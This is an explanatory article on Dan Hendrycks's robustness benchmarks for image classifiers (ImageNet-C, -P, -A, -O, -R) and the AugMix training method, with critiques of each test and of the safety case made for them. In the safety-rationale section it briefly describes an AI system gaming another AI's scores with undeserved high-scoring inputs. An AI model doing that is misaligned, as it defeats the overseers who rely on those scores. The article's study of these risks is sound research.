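# Dan Hendrycks's work on the robustness of image classifiers: ImageNet-C, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and AugMix

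## What is robustness to distribution shift, and why did Hendrycks call it safety research?

Dan Hendrycks is an American machine learning researcher and a co-founder of the Center for AI Safety. Image classifiers do much worse on pictures that differ from the ones they learned from, and Hendrycks worked on this problem with various co-authors between 2018 and 2022, as a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley. They built three well-known test sets. ImageNet-C contains photographs with added noise, blur, weather effects or compression, ImageNet-A contains unaltered photographs that a standard classifier gets wrong, and ImageNet-R contains paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of familiar objects. They also proposed new ways to train classifiers, including AugMix, which blends several altered versions of each training image. Hendrycks presented this work as a contribution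 to AI safety, and the argument for that view grew more ambitious over the years.

### The task and its vocabulary

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label. Researchers usually train classifiers on ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million training photographs, each with one of 1,000 labels such as "toucan" or "pelican", plus 50,000 more for validation. Top-1 error is the share of test photographs for which the classifier's first choice is wrong, even if its second is right. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) report a top-1 error of 23.9% for ResNet-50, a widely used network at the time.

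That figure holds for photographs similar to the training ones. Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. A classifier faces distribution shift if, for example, it learned to recognize birds from sunny holiday photos and then has to identify them in foggy images from a wildlife camera.

Two common practices may reduce the loss of accuracy under distribution shift. Data augmentation means training on altered copies of the training images. For example, a network trained on mirror images of pelicans as well as the originals should learn that the direction of the beak doesn't matter. Pretraining means training a model on a large, general dataset before tuning it on the target task.

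A model's mistakes are easier to handle if it indicates when it is uncertain. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) give the example of weather forecasting, where it rains on 70% of the occasions when a perfectly calibrated model predicts a 70% chance of rain. Out-of-distribution detection is the ability to recognise that an input belongs to none of the classes in the training data. A bird classifier with this ability would flag a photograph of a bicycle instead of naming the most similar bird.

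### Average case and worst case

"Robustness" has more than one meaning, and much of the later argument turns on which one is in play. Hendrycks and Dietterich start from ordinary accuracy, the probability that a classifier $f$ assigns the right label $y$ to an image $x$ from the usual distribution $\mathcal{D}$. They then define corruption robustness as

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\right].$$

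Here $C$ is a set of corruptions such as snow or motion blur. Pick one corruption $c$, apply it to the images, measure the accuracy, then average over all the corruptions in proportion to how often each occurs in the world. (Nobody knows those proportions very well. ImageNet-C simply gives its 15 corruption types equal weight.) Adversarial robustness replaces the average with a minimum:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b}\ \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big).$$

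Here $\delta$ is a change that an attacker adds to the pixel values, $\|\delta\|_p$ is its size, and $b$ is a small budget that the size may not exceed. With $p=\infty$, for instance, the budget limits the change to each pixel value. As written, the formula applies the same $\delta$ to every image, but attackers usually choose a separate $\delta$ for each image, which can only lower accuracy further.

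Average and worst-case accuracy can differ widely. Suppose a photograph can undergo a thousand equally likely small changes and the classifier fails on exactly one of them. Its average accuracy on that photograph is 99.9%, but its worst-case accuracy is zero because the attacker will choose the one change that works. Conversely, a classifier may withstand every change within the attacker's budget and still fail in fog, because fog alters most pixels by far more than the budget allows.

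Both patterns appear in experiments. Adversarial logit pairing was a defence against attackers that other researchers soon broke. Hendrycks and Dietterich still found that it made a network much steadier under slight everyday changes, such as a small tilt or a little extra brightness. On a reduced version of ImageNet, the network's top prediction changed 41% less often. They call this steadiness perturbation robustness. It is also an average, based on how often the prediction stays the same, whether or not it is correct.

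Adversarial training, which means training a network on attacked images, can make the network less robust to other kinds of change. In a 2019 comment, Justin Gilmer, a researcher at Google, and Hendrycks pointed out that it cut accuracy on foggy pictures from 85.7% to 55.3%. It helped against fine-grained disturbances and hurt against broad, smooth ones. They were responding to Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who had traced adversarial examples to patterns that help classification but that people cannot perceive. Gilmer and Hendrycks saw this as a special case of a familiar problem, that models rely on superficial correlations which fail when the data change. They cited networks that reached 50% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet pictures filtered so severely that people saw only grey. They argued that adversarial training only replaces one set of superficial cues with another. They urged researchers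 to define robustness more broadly and build harder, more varied tests, and they considered work on tiny pixel changes mostly detached from real security. Ilyas and colleagues agreed that such changes are a very small part of what models should withstand, but said they were interested in what people can and cannot perceive.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) had already made a similar complaint about security in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, where they questioned whether the many proposed defences answered any concrete threat. Ian Goodfellow (2018) also favoured a broad definition of "adversarial example", under which an attacker designs the input to cause a mistake but need not keep the change small. Hendrycks later broadened the term further to include the "natural adversarial examples" in ImageNet-A, which are photographs that a classifier got wrong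 without an attacker's involvement.

The average and the worst case are related, though. Gilmer (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argued with three co-authors that failures under attack and failures under random noise are two forms of the same phenomenon. Geometry makes this plausible. Suppose a flat boundary separates the images a classifier gets right from those it gets wrong, and random noise of strength $\sigma$ in each pixel value pushes a photograph across that boundary 1% of the time. The boundary is then only about $2.3\sigma$ from the photograph. The noisy images are about $390\sigma$ away, because a picture of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has some 150,000 values for the noise to alter. An attacker who moves the image straight towards the boundary therefore needs a change less than a hundredth the size of the random one. If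 the boundary is roughly like this, classifiers that make fewer errors in noise should also be more resistant to attack. The fog result doesn't refute this, since fog doesn't alter each pixel independently, but it does show that the relationship doesn't extend to corruptions in general.

### The papers, 2018 to 2022

Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich, of Oregon State University, circulated a first version of the ImageNet-C paper in 2018 and published the final one in 2019. That year Hendrycks also wrote two related papers with Mantas Mazeika, one on out-of-distribution detection (with Dietterich) and one on pretraining (with Kimin Lee). ImageNet-A first appeared in 2019 too, with Jacob Steinhardt and Dawn Song among the co-authors. AugMix, which Gilmer co-wrote, followed around the start of 2020. ImageNet-R came out in 2021, with Song, Steinhardt and Gilmer among the co-authors. Hendrycks was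 by then also writing about research priorities, in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), with Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Steinhardt, and in a guide to analysing existential risk (2022), with Mazeika.

Hendrycks and Dietterich acknowledge a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from advanced technology, so people worried about catastrophe were funding the work early on. The ImageNet-C paper itself makes a more modest safety case. People were starting to use classifiers in safety-critical systems, and the classifiers of the time handled snow and blur badly, although human vision copes with both.

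### From foggy photographs to large harms

Hendrycks and colleagues made the broader case in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. They define ML safety as research that makes the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, with an emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks, and divide it into four areas. Robustness is about withstanding hazards, while monitoring is about noticing them and includes calibration and the detection of unfamiliar inputs. Alignment concerns the goals that systems pursue, and systemic safety concerns the setting in which people use them, including its cybersecurity.

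Hendrycks and colleagues define robustness to include resistance both to attackers and to "Black Swans", meaning rare events outside prior experience that do great damage. Their leading example is the stop sign, which can be tilted, half hidden or displayed on an LED panel. Sometimes a driver should ignore one, as when it is printed on a shirt or a traffic officer is holding it upside down. Each case is rare, but one misreading can kill somebody. AIhub's *unsolved ml safety problems* (2021), a summary of the paper, illustrates the same point with an ambulance in front of a green light, birds on the road and the reflection of a pedestrian. The paper's example of harm on a larger scale is the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading systems overreacted to unusual market conditions, amplified one another's reactions and wiped about a trillion dollars off share values within minutes.

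The argument that rare events can lead to large harms thus rests on two claims. The first is that a small share of unusual cases can account for much of the damage, so a model with a good average score may still make the errors that matter most. This is persuasive but slightly awkward for ImageNet-C, whose headline score is an average over common corruptions. The second is that connected systems amplify errors. The Flash Crash supports this reasonably well, but it was a failure of interacting trading programs that no test of single photographs would have revealed. Hendrycks and colleagues seem aware of this gap. They cite ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R as existing benchmarks, then call for tests with feedback loops and for work on agents that competently do the wrong thing, such as a digital assistant that knows how to book a flight but books one to the wrong city.

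Hendrycks and colleagues also state that they chose problems where greater capabilities can be expected to decrease safety, or that are otherwise likely to become harder within the decade. Robustness to rare events qualifies mainly on the second criterion. They do not argue that more capable classifiers get worse at recognising a bird in fog, which would be hard to defend. They expected future systems to work in larger and more connected environments, where extreme events are more extreme, and they doubted that data alone would help, since models with petabytes of driving data still struggled with unusual road scenes.

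The 2021 paper hardly mentions existential risk. In comments for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of safety research, Hendrycks explained that the authors had kept the subject implicit so as not to alienate academic readers. He argued that an AI system that pursues goals may misread a novel situation and start optimising hard for the wrong thing. If the system is powerful enough, one such accident could be catastrophic. Resistance to attackers matters because developers may train one AI system to score the behaviour of another, which gives the second an incentive to find inputs that earn high scores without deserving them, as an attacker would. Hendrycks regarded robustness to rare events as a simpler problem on the way to resisting attackers.

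In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), Hendrycks and Mazeika express this reasoning in terms from safety engineering. They treat risk as an interaction of hazard, exposure and vulnerability. A driver can reduce the hazard by slowing down, the exposure by taking safer roads and the vulnerability by wearing a seatbelt. Robustness research, like the seatbelt, reduces vulnerability. They also count reliability in "nines". A system that succeeds with probability $p$ has $-\log_{10}(1-p)$ nines, so 90% is one nine and 99.99% is four. ResNet-50, which classifies 76.1% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly, has about 0.6. They argue that for a hazard that could end civilisation, every further nine remains valuable because it cuts the chance of failure tenfold.

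However, that paper's list of concrete problems covers only adversarial robustness under robustness. The list omits the 2021 heading on rare events, where ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R fit most naturally, although the paper's general definition of robustness still mentions unusual situations.

### The rule about capabilities

More capable models can be safer or more dangerous, so a method that raises a safety score by making the model better at everything has an unclear effect on overall safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore also ask researchers to report changes in both the safety metric and a correlate of general capability, and to show that safety improved more than it would have by default. One correlate they suggest is ImageNet accuracy, which makes this condition directly relevant to the earlier image work.

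By this standard, pretraining is a doubtful safety method. Hendrycks and Mazeika list it among the general advances that happen to improve robustness, citing their own 2019 paper as evidence. Adversarial training clearly meets the standard because it lowers accuracy on clean images and makes training more expensive, though they concede that these drawbacks keep most practitioners from using it. The standard is awkward for ImageNet-C, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, because a score on any of them also measures how well a model recognises ImageNet objects. Whether such scores merely follow general capability is an empirical question. In a 2022 post on open problems in existential risk, Thomas Woodside and Hendrycks argued that higher accuracy on familiar data does not necessarily bring high robustness, and pointed out that no model had human-level robustness even on MNIST, a simple set of handwritten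 digits.

Hendrycks and Mazeika also answer objections to the rule, including the claim that researchers must advance capabilities to study long-term safety. They reply that many neglected safety problems don't require such advances, and that others will make them anyway. They don't address the drawback that a strict reading of the rule would give no credit for reducing a model's mistakes, even though a model that makes fewer mistakes is less likely to crash a car, whatever else it can do.

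Woodside and Hendrycks list the main objections to counting image robustness as work on catastrophic risk. Most research on attacks studies particular kinds of change to images and neglects unforeseen or large ones. Little of what researchers learn from images seems to carry over to text, and it is unclear how much image-like signals will matter to powerful AI outside perception. They study images anyway because attacks are strongest there. An attacker can follow the gradient, the direction in which a tiny change to the pixels most increases the classifier's error, whereas attacks on text were weaker and often could not use this method. Images are therefore the most direct way to study defence against a powerful optimiser, which is what Woodside and Hendrycks fear future AI systems will be.

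This is a reasonable defence of adversarial robustness, but a much weaker one of ImageNet-C or ImageNet-R, where nothing is optimising against the classifier. The case for those tests has to rest on the claim about reliability in unusual situations, and no image experiment had tested the analogy between a mislabelled photograph and a powerful agent pursuing the wrong goal. Hendrycks had another reason for favouring such problems that doesn't depend on the analogy. He wanted more than a third of machine learning researchers to work on safety, thought that research agendas solely about human-level AI would never attract them, and hoped to win them over with interesting problems that already mattered.

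## How do the test sets expose failures?

All five test sets are used on classifiers already trained on ImageNet, but their pictures come from different places. Hendrycks and Dietterich made ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P by altering ordinary photographs with a computer program. For ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O, Hendrycks and other co-authors searched unaltered photographs for ones that fooled ResNet-50, and for ImageNet-R they collected renditions. How the pictures were made or chosen affects what a low score means. A classifier that does badly on a random batch of artificially fogged photographs will probably do badly on others with the same fog. But a low score on photographs chosen because a classifier failed on them doesn't show how often the classifier being tested would fail in ordinary use.

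### ImageNet-C: damaged photographs

Hendrycks and Dietterich applied 15 types of corruption to the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. They also supplied four extra types for tuning a method before testing it on the main 15.

| Group | Test corruptions | Extra corruption for validation |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Speckle noise |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
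| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Spatter (rain or mud on the lens) |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression | Saturation |

Each type of corruption imitates an effect with an everyday cause. For instance, Gaussian noise appears in poor light, and zoom blur when a camera moves quickly towards an object. Each of the 15 types has five severities, from barely noticeable to nearly unrecognisable, so each photograph has 75 damaged versions. Where possible, the corruption also varies within a severity. Every picture gets a newly generated fog cloud, for example.

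Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the 15 test corruptions, and to say so clearly if they do. They want to know how a classifier handles corruptions it hasn't been trained on, since people have little trouble with unfamiliar distortions such as a new Instagram filter. They allow training on other datasets and other distortions.

Some corruptions are much harder than others. AlexNet, the 2012 network that made deep learning popular in computer vision, gets 56.5% of pictures wrong on average when their brightness changes, but 92.3% wrong under impulse noise. The scoring therefore compares each classifier with AlexNet. If $E_{s,c}^{f}$ is the top-1 error of classifier $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

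$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{f}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}.$$

The result is usually given as a percentage. The mean corruption error (mCE) is its average over the 15 corruption types. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower scores are better.

A classifier can lower its mCE just by getting better at recognising objects in any picture, damaged or not. To separate the two, Hendrycks and Dietterich also define a relative corruption error, which subtracts each network's error on clean photographs first:

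$$\text{Relative CE}_c^f=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{s,c}^{f}-E_{\text{clean}}^{f}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}-E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\right)}.$$

Corruption error and relative corruption error can differ widely, as an invented example shows. Suppose a new classifier gets 24% of clean photographs wrong, and 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80% wrong at the five severities of some corruption, while AlexNet gets 44% wrong on clean photographs and 60, 67, 75, 84 and 89% wrong on corrupted ones. The errors on corrupted photographs add up to 300 for the new classifier and 375 for AlexNet, which gives a corruption error of 80. But corruption adds 180 points to the new classifier's errors (300 minus five times 24) and only 155 to AlexNet's (375 minus five times 44), so the relative corruption error is 116. The new classifier makes fewer mistakes than AlexNet at every severity,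 but corruption raises its error rate more on average.

Real networks showed the same pattern. The mCE fell from 100 for AlexNet to 76.7 for ResNet-50, while ResNet-50's relative mCE was 105. In ordinary error rates, the published figures imply that average error on corrupted pictures fell by 18 points, from about 79% to about 61%, while error on clean photographs fell by almost 20 points. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness in itself had barely changed. Relying on earlier studies for the comparison with people, they also concluded that supposedly superhuman classifiers were "decidedly subhuman".

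The relative score is slightly biased against accurate networks, though, because error can't exceed 100%. AlexNet's error starts at 43.5%, so it can rise by at most 56.5 points, whereas ResNet-50's can rise by 76.1. Under heavy noise, AlexNet's error gets close to that limit. A relative mCE of 105 is therefore decent evidence that robustness had not improved much, but weak evidence that it had got worse. The average also hides large differences between corruptions. ResNet-50's relative corruption error was only 62 for brightness and 79 for fog, but 132 for JPEG compression and 146 for elastic stretching.

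Another complaint is that ImageNet-C has three kinds of noise and four of blur but no occlusion, translation or rotation. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) raised it in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, where they also tested whether the similar types are redundant, using five broad groups of ImageNet animals. An ordinary ResNet-18 kept between 79% and 87% of its clean accuracy on noisy pictures, depending on the noise. After training on any one of three noises, it kept at least 96% on all three. The results for blur were similar.

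If this holds for the full 1,000 classes, almost half of the mCE depends on two abilities. It would also weaken the rule about training, because a network could train on speckle noise, which is outside the test, and become better at handling the three noises in the test. The overlap may be smaller in harder tasks, and 1,000 classes are harder to tell apart than five animal groups. Hendrycks and Dietterich also cite earlier work in which training on one type of blur did not help with other types.

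### ImageNet-P: sequences of tiny changes

ImageNet-P, the companion set to ImageNet-C, adds translation and rotation. Hendrycks and Dietterich turned each validation photograph into sequences of more than 30 frames, each only slightly different from the next. In a translation sequence, for example, the picture slides sideways one pixel at a time. There are ten kinds of sequence: two of noise, two of blur, and one each for snow, brightness, translation, rotation, tilt and scale. Neither set includes occlusion by other objects, although snow and spatter hide parts of a picture.

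The main measure is the flip probability, or how often the classifier's first choice changes from one frame to the next. For $m$ sequences of $n$ frames with perturbation $p$, it is

$$\text{flip probability}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{k_i}{n-1},$$

where $k_i$ is the number of frames in sequence $i$ that get a different label from the frame before. The first frame has no predecessor, so at most $n-1$ frames can count. Noise sequences need a small adjustment, since their frames are separate noisy copies of one photograph. There $k_i$ is the number of frames that get a different label from the clean original.

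ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, had a flip probability of 15.6% on scale sequences. At that rate, its predicted label changes nearly five times in 30 steps as the object grows or shrinks a little. The published figures imply flip probabilities of about 7% for translation and 9% for rotation.

Flip probability ignores whether the labels are right, so a classifier that gave every image the same label would score a perfect zero. Among real networks, too, a more stable one is not always more accurate on corrupted images, as these baseline results from Hendrycks and Dietterich show. The mean flip rate is a network's flip probability divided by AlexNet's, averaged over the ten kinds of sequence.

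| Network | Clean error (%) | mCE | Relative mCE | Mean flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0 | 93.5 | 123.3 | 74.9 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 | 66.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 | 72.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 | 58.0 |

VGG-19 does worse than ResNet-18 on corrupted pictures but flips less often.

### ImageNet-A: photographs that fooled ResNet-50

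Corruptions made by a program leave open whether classifiers also fail on clear, unaltered photographs. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, went looking for such failures. They first picked 200 ImageNet classes that are hard to excuse confusing. Mistaking a Persian cat for a candle shows more about a classifier's faults than mistaking a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier. They then filtered a large pool of photographs for each class. For dragonflies, the steps were:

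1. They downloaded 81,413 photographs from iNaturalist, a website where users label pictures of wildlife. (Flickr and the search engine DuckDuckGo were other sources.)
2. They ran two versions of ResNet-50 on ten crops of each photograph. They deleted the photograph if any crop got the right label, or if either network gave the right class more than 15% confidence. This left 8,925.
3. They limited each particular confusion, such as Persian cat for lynx, to 15 appearances, so that a few common mistakes would not dominate. The shortlist had 1,452 dragonflies.
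4. Graduate students chose clear photographs showing only one of the classes. They kept 80, and could have kept hundreds more with more time.

The 15% rule removes near misses, in which the network ranks the right answer a close second. The finished set has 7,500 photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate their graduate students' accuracy on it at about 90%. DenseNet-121, which was not used for the filtering, got about 2% right, whereas ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90% on standard ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes.

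After looking through tens of thousands of candidate images, Hendrycks and colleagues identified several causes of the mistakes. Networks apply some classes too broadly, for example by labeling thin radiating lines as a harvestman (a long-legged relative of spiders). They also rely on things that often appear near an object, associating snow with shovels and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. Networks labeled pictures of a swimming alligator as "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel".

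### What the filter does to the score

ImageNet-A includes only photographs that ResNet-50 misclassified, so only other networks' scores are informative. Those scores depend on how similar the networks' mistakes are to ResNet-50's. If two classifiers each get 10% of photographs wrong, the second would get 90% of the first one's failures right if their mistakes were unrelated, but none if their mistakes were identical. A test set chosen by one model's mistakes therefore partly measures similarity to that model, and a classifier could score better by failing on different photographs without making fewer mistakes overall.

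*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) supports this worry. It plots accuracy on ImageNet-A against ordinary accuracy for many networks, and the curve bends sharply at ResNet-50. Networks less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance, which is 0.5% with 200 classes. For more accurate networks, each extra percentage point on ordinary photographs came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. Test sets collected without such a filter showed smaller initial losses and slower recovery. Taori and colleagues point to a similar case in language research, where filtering produced a test on which the best model got 59%. Two months later a new model, BERT, got 86%, slightly more than a human expert. They conclude that filtering can produce tests that are hard only for a particular class of existing models.

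The photographs in ImageNet-A fool many networks besides ResNet-50, the network used to select them. Hendrycks and colleagues report accuracies of 1.8% for AlexNet, 2.1% for VGG-19 and 2.2% for DenseNet-121. The photographs also fooled vision transformers, which work quite differently from these networks, though less often. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) independently found that 801 of 962 models got less than 30% right. These results are hard to explain as a quirk of ResNet-50, and they show that many networks share weaknesses. They don't make the set a neutral way to rank networks, however, because ResNet-50's errors still determined which photographs were included.

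Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, suspected that the ImageNet-A photographs are difficult because of their backgrounds, which are often large, cluttered or unusual. Most stingrays in ImageNet are in water, for instance, but some in ImageNet-A are lying on a shore. For 100 of the photographs, Li and colleagues mapped which regions had influenced a network's answer. In about 70% of the mistakes, those regions did not overlap the object.

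Li and colleagues had ten volunteers draw a box around each object in ImageNet-A and gave classifiers only the contents of the box. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 0% to 25.17%. Cropping also enlarged the object, since the cropped picture filled the same input as the whole photograph had. When they kept objects near their original size, accuracy was 16.94%, so removing the background explains roughly two thirds of the improvement and enlargement the rest. *ImageNet-Hard* (2023) found that objects in ImageNet-A tend to be near the centre, and that zooming in there raised the accuracy of every ImageNet-trained model tested. A classifier might therefore score better by learning to zoom rather than by recognising unusual objects.

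A classifier misled by a background has still failed, and a stingray on a beach is the kind of unusual case that the safety argument is about. Missing a fox that shrinks to a few pixels when the software resizes the photograph is a less serious failure, and many practical systems locate objects before classifying them. Even after cropping, ResNet-50 was wrong about three quarters of the time, so the background is far from the whole explanation for its errors.

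Mistakes in the set explain even less. While cropping, Li and colleagues removed 127 photographs, under 2% of the set, because they showed objects from several classes or the volunteers could not find the labelled object. One photograph labelled "ambulance" contained no ambulance. They also built a harder collection of cropped pictures that ResNet-50 still got wrong, and tested two trained volunteers on 600 of them. The volunteers got 79.5% and 76.7% right, well above any classifier in the comparison. This suggests that some of the photographs are hard for people too, but it doesn't refute the 90% estimate, because these pictures are not a fair sample of ImageNet-A.

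### ImageNet-O: confident answers about unfamiliar objects

The same filtering can test out-of-distribution detection. ImageNet-O contains 2,000 photographs of things outside ImageNet's usual 1,000 classes. A common detection method flags an image when the classifier's confidence is low, so Hendrycks and colleagues kept pictures to which ResNet-50 gave a familiar label with high confidence, which this method misses. They took the pictures from ImageNet-22K, a larger collection gathered in the same way as the standard one, so that a detector could not succeed just by picking up on a different style of photograph. Earlier tests had used textures or artificial blobs, whereas ImageNet-O includes a *Tyrannosaurus rex*, which looks much like the triceratops, one of ImageNet's usual classes.

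To score a classifier, Hendrycks and colleagues mix these pictures with ordinary ones from 200 familiar classes and rank them all by the classifier's confidence, lowest first. They go down the ranking, flagging each picture as unfamiliar, and track precision, the share of flagged pictures that really are unfamiliar, against recall, the share of unfamiliar pictures flagged so far. The area under the resulting curve is 100% for a perfect ranking and about 16.67% for a random one, because one picture in six is unfamiliar. ResNet-50 scored 16.2%, slightly worse than chance. The filter makes a poor result for ResNet-50 almost inevitable, but DenseNet-121 scored 16.1% and VGG-19 scored 16.8%, so the failure is not limited to ResNet-50.

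Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, examined a random sample of 400 of the "unfamiliar" pictures by hand and found that 20.2% of the clear cases showed something from ImageNet's 1,000 classes. For example, ImageNet-22K has a separate class for pickles, but many pickles are cucumbers, which ImageNet includes. The test therefore penalises a classifier for correctly and confidently recognising a cucumber and rewards a weaker one for being unsure. This is a serious flaw in a test meant to reward good judgement about uncertainty. The problem may be smaller in the original set-up, which counts only 200 classes as familiar, whereas Bitterwolf and colleagues checked against all 1,000.

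### ImageNet-R: drawings, toys and tattoos

ImageNet-R tests whether a classifier can recognise a known object in an unfamiliar style. The idea goes back to *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2018), which introduced Icons-50, a set of 10,000 icons in 50 classes collected from companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft. Hendrycks and Dietterich trained networks on every style except Microsoft's and tested them on Microsoft's icons. A small ResNet got 58.3% right. When they instead held back one version of icons that existed in several versions, the same type of network got 97.2%. The main difficulty was therefore the change of style rather than a shortage of training pictures. The final version of the paper dropped Icons-50 and introduced ImageNet-P.

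In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to ImageNet on a much larger scale. They gathered 30,000 renditions of objects from 200 classes, including paintings, origami, embroidery, sculptures and video-game images. ImageNet's annotators had instructions to collect only photographs, so its training set contained few such renditions.

Most of the renditions came from Flickr searches that combined an object with a style, such as "lighthouse cartoon". Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk picked the pictures that showed the object, and graduate students then checked the labels and removed pictures that fitted more than one class. Hendrycks and colleagues also added line drawings from an existing dataset. They left out mirrored duplicates, completely black images and a "pirate ship" class that the dataset's makers had collected incorrectly.

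ResNet-50 misclassified 63.9% of the renditions in ImageNet-R, compared with 7.9% of ordinary photographs from the same classes. This gap is easier to interpret than the scores on ImageNet-A because nobody removed the renditions that ResNet-50 recognised. But it is still an average over whatever mixture of styles the searches produced, and the choice of classes favoured objects that artists often depict, such as strawberries.

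Photographs and renditions are also hard to tell apart in some cases. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) reports a manual check of 1,000 images from each of 12 test sets, including ImageNet-R. Almost all the sets that researchers usually treat as purely photographs or purely renditions contained some images of the wrong kind. Ambiguous images had to be put in a third category. The check distinguished photographs from renditions mainly by texture, which is also the cue that Hendrycks and colleagues suspected classifiers of relying on too heavily.

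## Which changes to training helped, and by how much?

Between 2019 and 2021, Hendrycks and various co-authors tried five changes to training. All five raised robustness scores without losing much accuracy on clean photographs. AugMix, DeepAugment and PixMix alter the training images. The other two add training, either on a larger dataset beforehand or on a second task alongside classification. The biggest improvement on ImageNet-C came from combining AugMix and DeepAugment, which cut ResNet-50's mean corruption error (mCE) from 76.7 to 53.6. It is less clear how much of such a gain would carry over to corruptions outside the test set.

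### AugMix

A network that trains on one kind of altered picture tends to memorise that alteration, so variety matters. Applying several operations in a row gives variety, but the picture can soon become unrecognisable. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AUGMIX*, got round this by blending several altered versions of a photograph with the original:

1. AugMix makes three altered versions of the photograph. Each comes from a chain of one to three random operations, such as rotating the picture, shifting it sideways or reducing its number of colour levels.
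2. It averages the three versions pixel by pixel, using random weights $w_1, w_2, w_3$ that add up to 1. The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, set so that every way of dividing the total is equally likely.
3. It blends the result with the original, using a random share $m$ from a Beta distribution, set so that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely:

$$x_{\text{augmix}}=m\,x_{\text{orig}}+(1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3}w_i\,\text{chain}_i(x_{\text{orig}}).$$

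If $m$ is 0.4 and the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the final picture is 40% original, with 30%, 18% and 12% from the three altered versions. On average, the original photograph makes up half of the final picture.

AugMix produces two such blends of each photograph and penalises the network for treating them differently from the original. If $p_{\text{orig}}$, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the network's predicted probabilities for the three pictures, and $y$ is the correct label, training minimises

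$$\mathcal{L}(p_{\text{orig}},y)+\lambda\,\text{JS}(p_{\text{orig}};p_1;p_2).$$

The first term is the usual classification loss, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far the three predictions are from their average $M$:

$$\text{JS}=\tfrac13\big(\text{KL}[p_{\text{orig}}\|M]+\text{KL}[p_1\|M]+\text{KL}[p_2\|M]\big),\qquad \text{KL}[p\|M]=\sum_k p_k\ln\frac{p_k}{M_k}.$$

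Suppose there are two classes, and the network predicts (0.9, 0.1) for the original and (0.6, 0.4) for each blend. The average prediction is (0.7, 0.3). The KL terms are about 0.116 for the original and 0.023 for each blend, so the divergence, which is their mean, is about 0.054 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). All three predictions favour the first class, but the loss still includes a penalty because the network is less confident about the blends. The correct label appears only in the first term of the loss, so the blends affect training only through the divergence.

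On ImageNet, AugMix cut ResNet-50's mCE from 80.6 to 68.4 and its mean flip rate on slightly changing pictures from 57.2 to 37.4. Error on clean photographs also fell, from 23.9% to 22.4%. Scores improved on all 15 corruptions, with gains ranging from 7 points for brightness to 21 points for contrast.

Hendrycks and colleagues also used CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny images in ten classes, and CIFAR-10-C, which applies the ImageNet-C corruptions to its test images. They measured calibration error, the root-mean-square gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy. Averaged over four networks, AugMix reduced it from 23.0% to 8.5% on corrupted images and from 5.7% to 3.6% on clean ones. Mixup, an earlier method that blends pairs of training images and their labels, cut it to 11.4% on corrupted images but raised it to 13.9% on clean ones.

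To find out which parts of AugMix mattered, they trained one type of network with different combinations of them:

| Training | Error on CIFAR-10-C (%) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 26.9 |
| One random chain of operations | 17.0 |
| One random chain, with consistency loss | 14.7 |
| Mixed chains, without consistency loss | 13.1 |
| Full AugMix | 11.2 |

Random operations alone account for about 10 points of AugMix's nearly 16-point reduction in error. Mixing adds more than the consistency loss, though each helps when added to the other. AutoAugment, which searches for the combinations of operations that give the best accuracy, lowered the error only to 23.9% with the same type of network, so variety seems to have mattered more than careful selection.

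### Did the training pictures resemble the test?

AugMix takes its operations from AutoAugment's list but leaves out changes to contrast, colour, brightness and sharpness, as well as Cutout, which masks part of the picture. It also uses no noise or blur, following the rule against training on the test corruptions.

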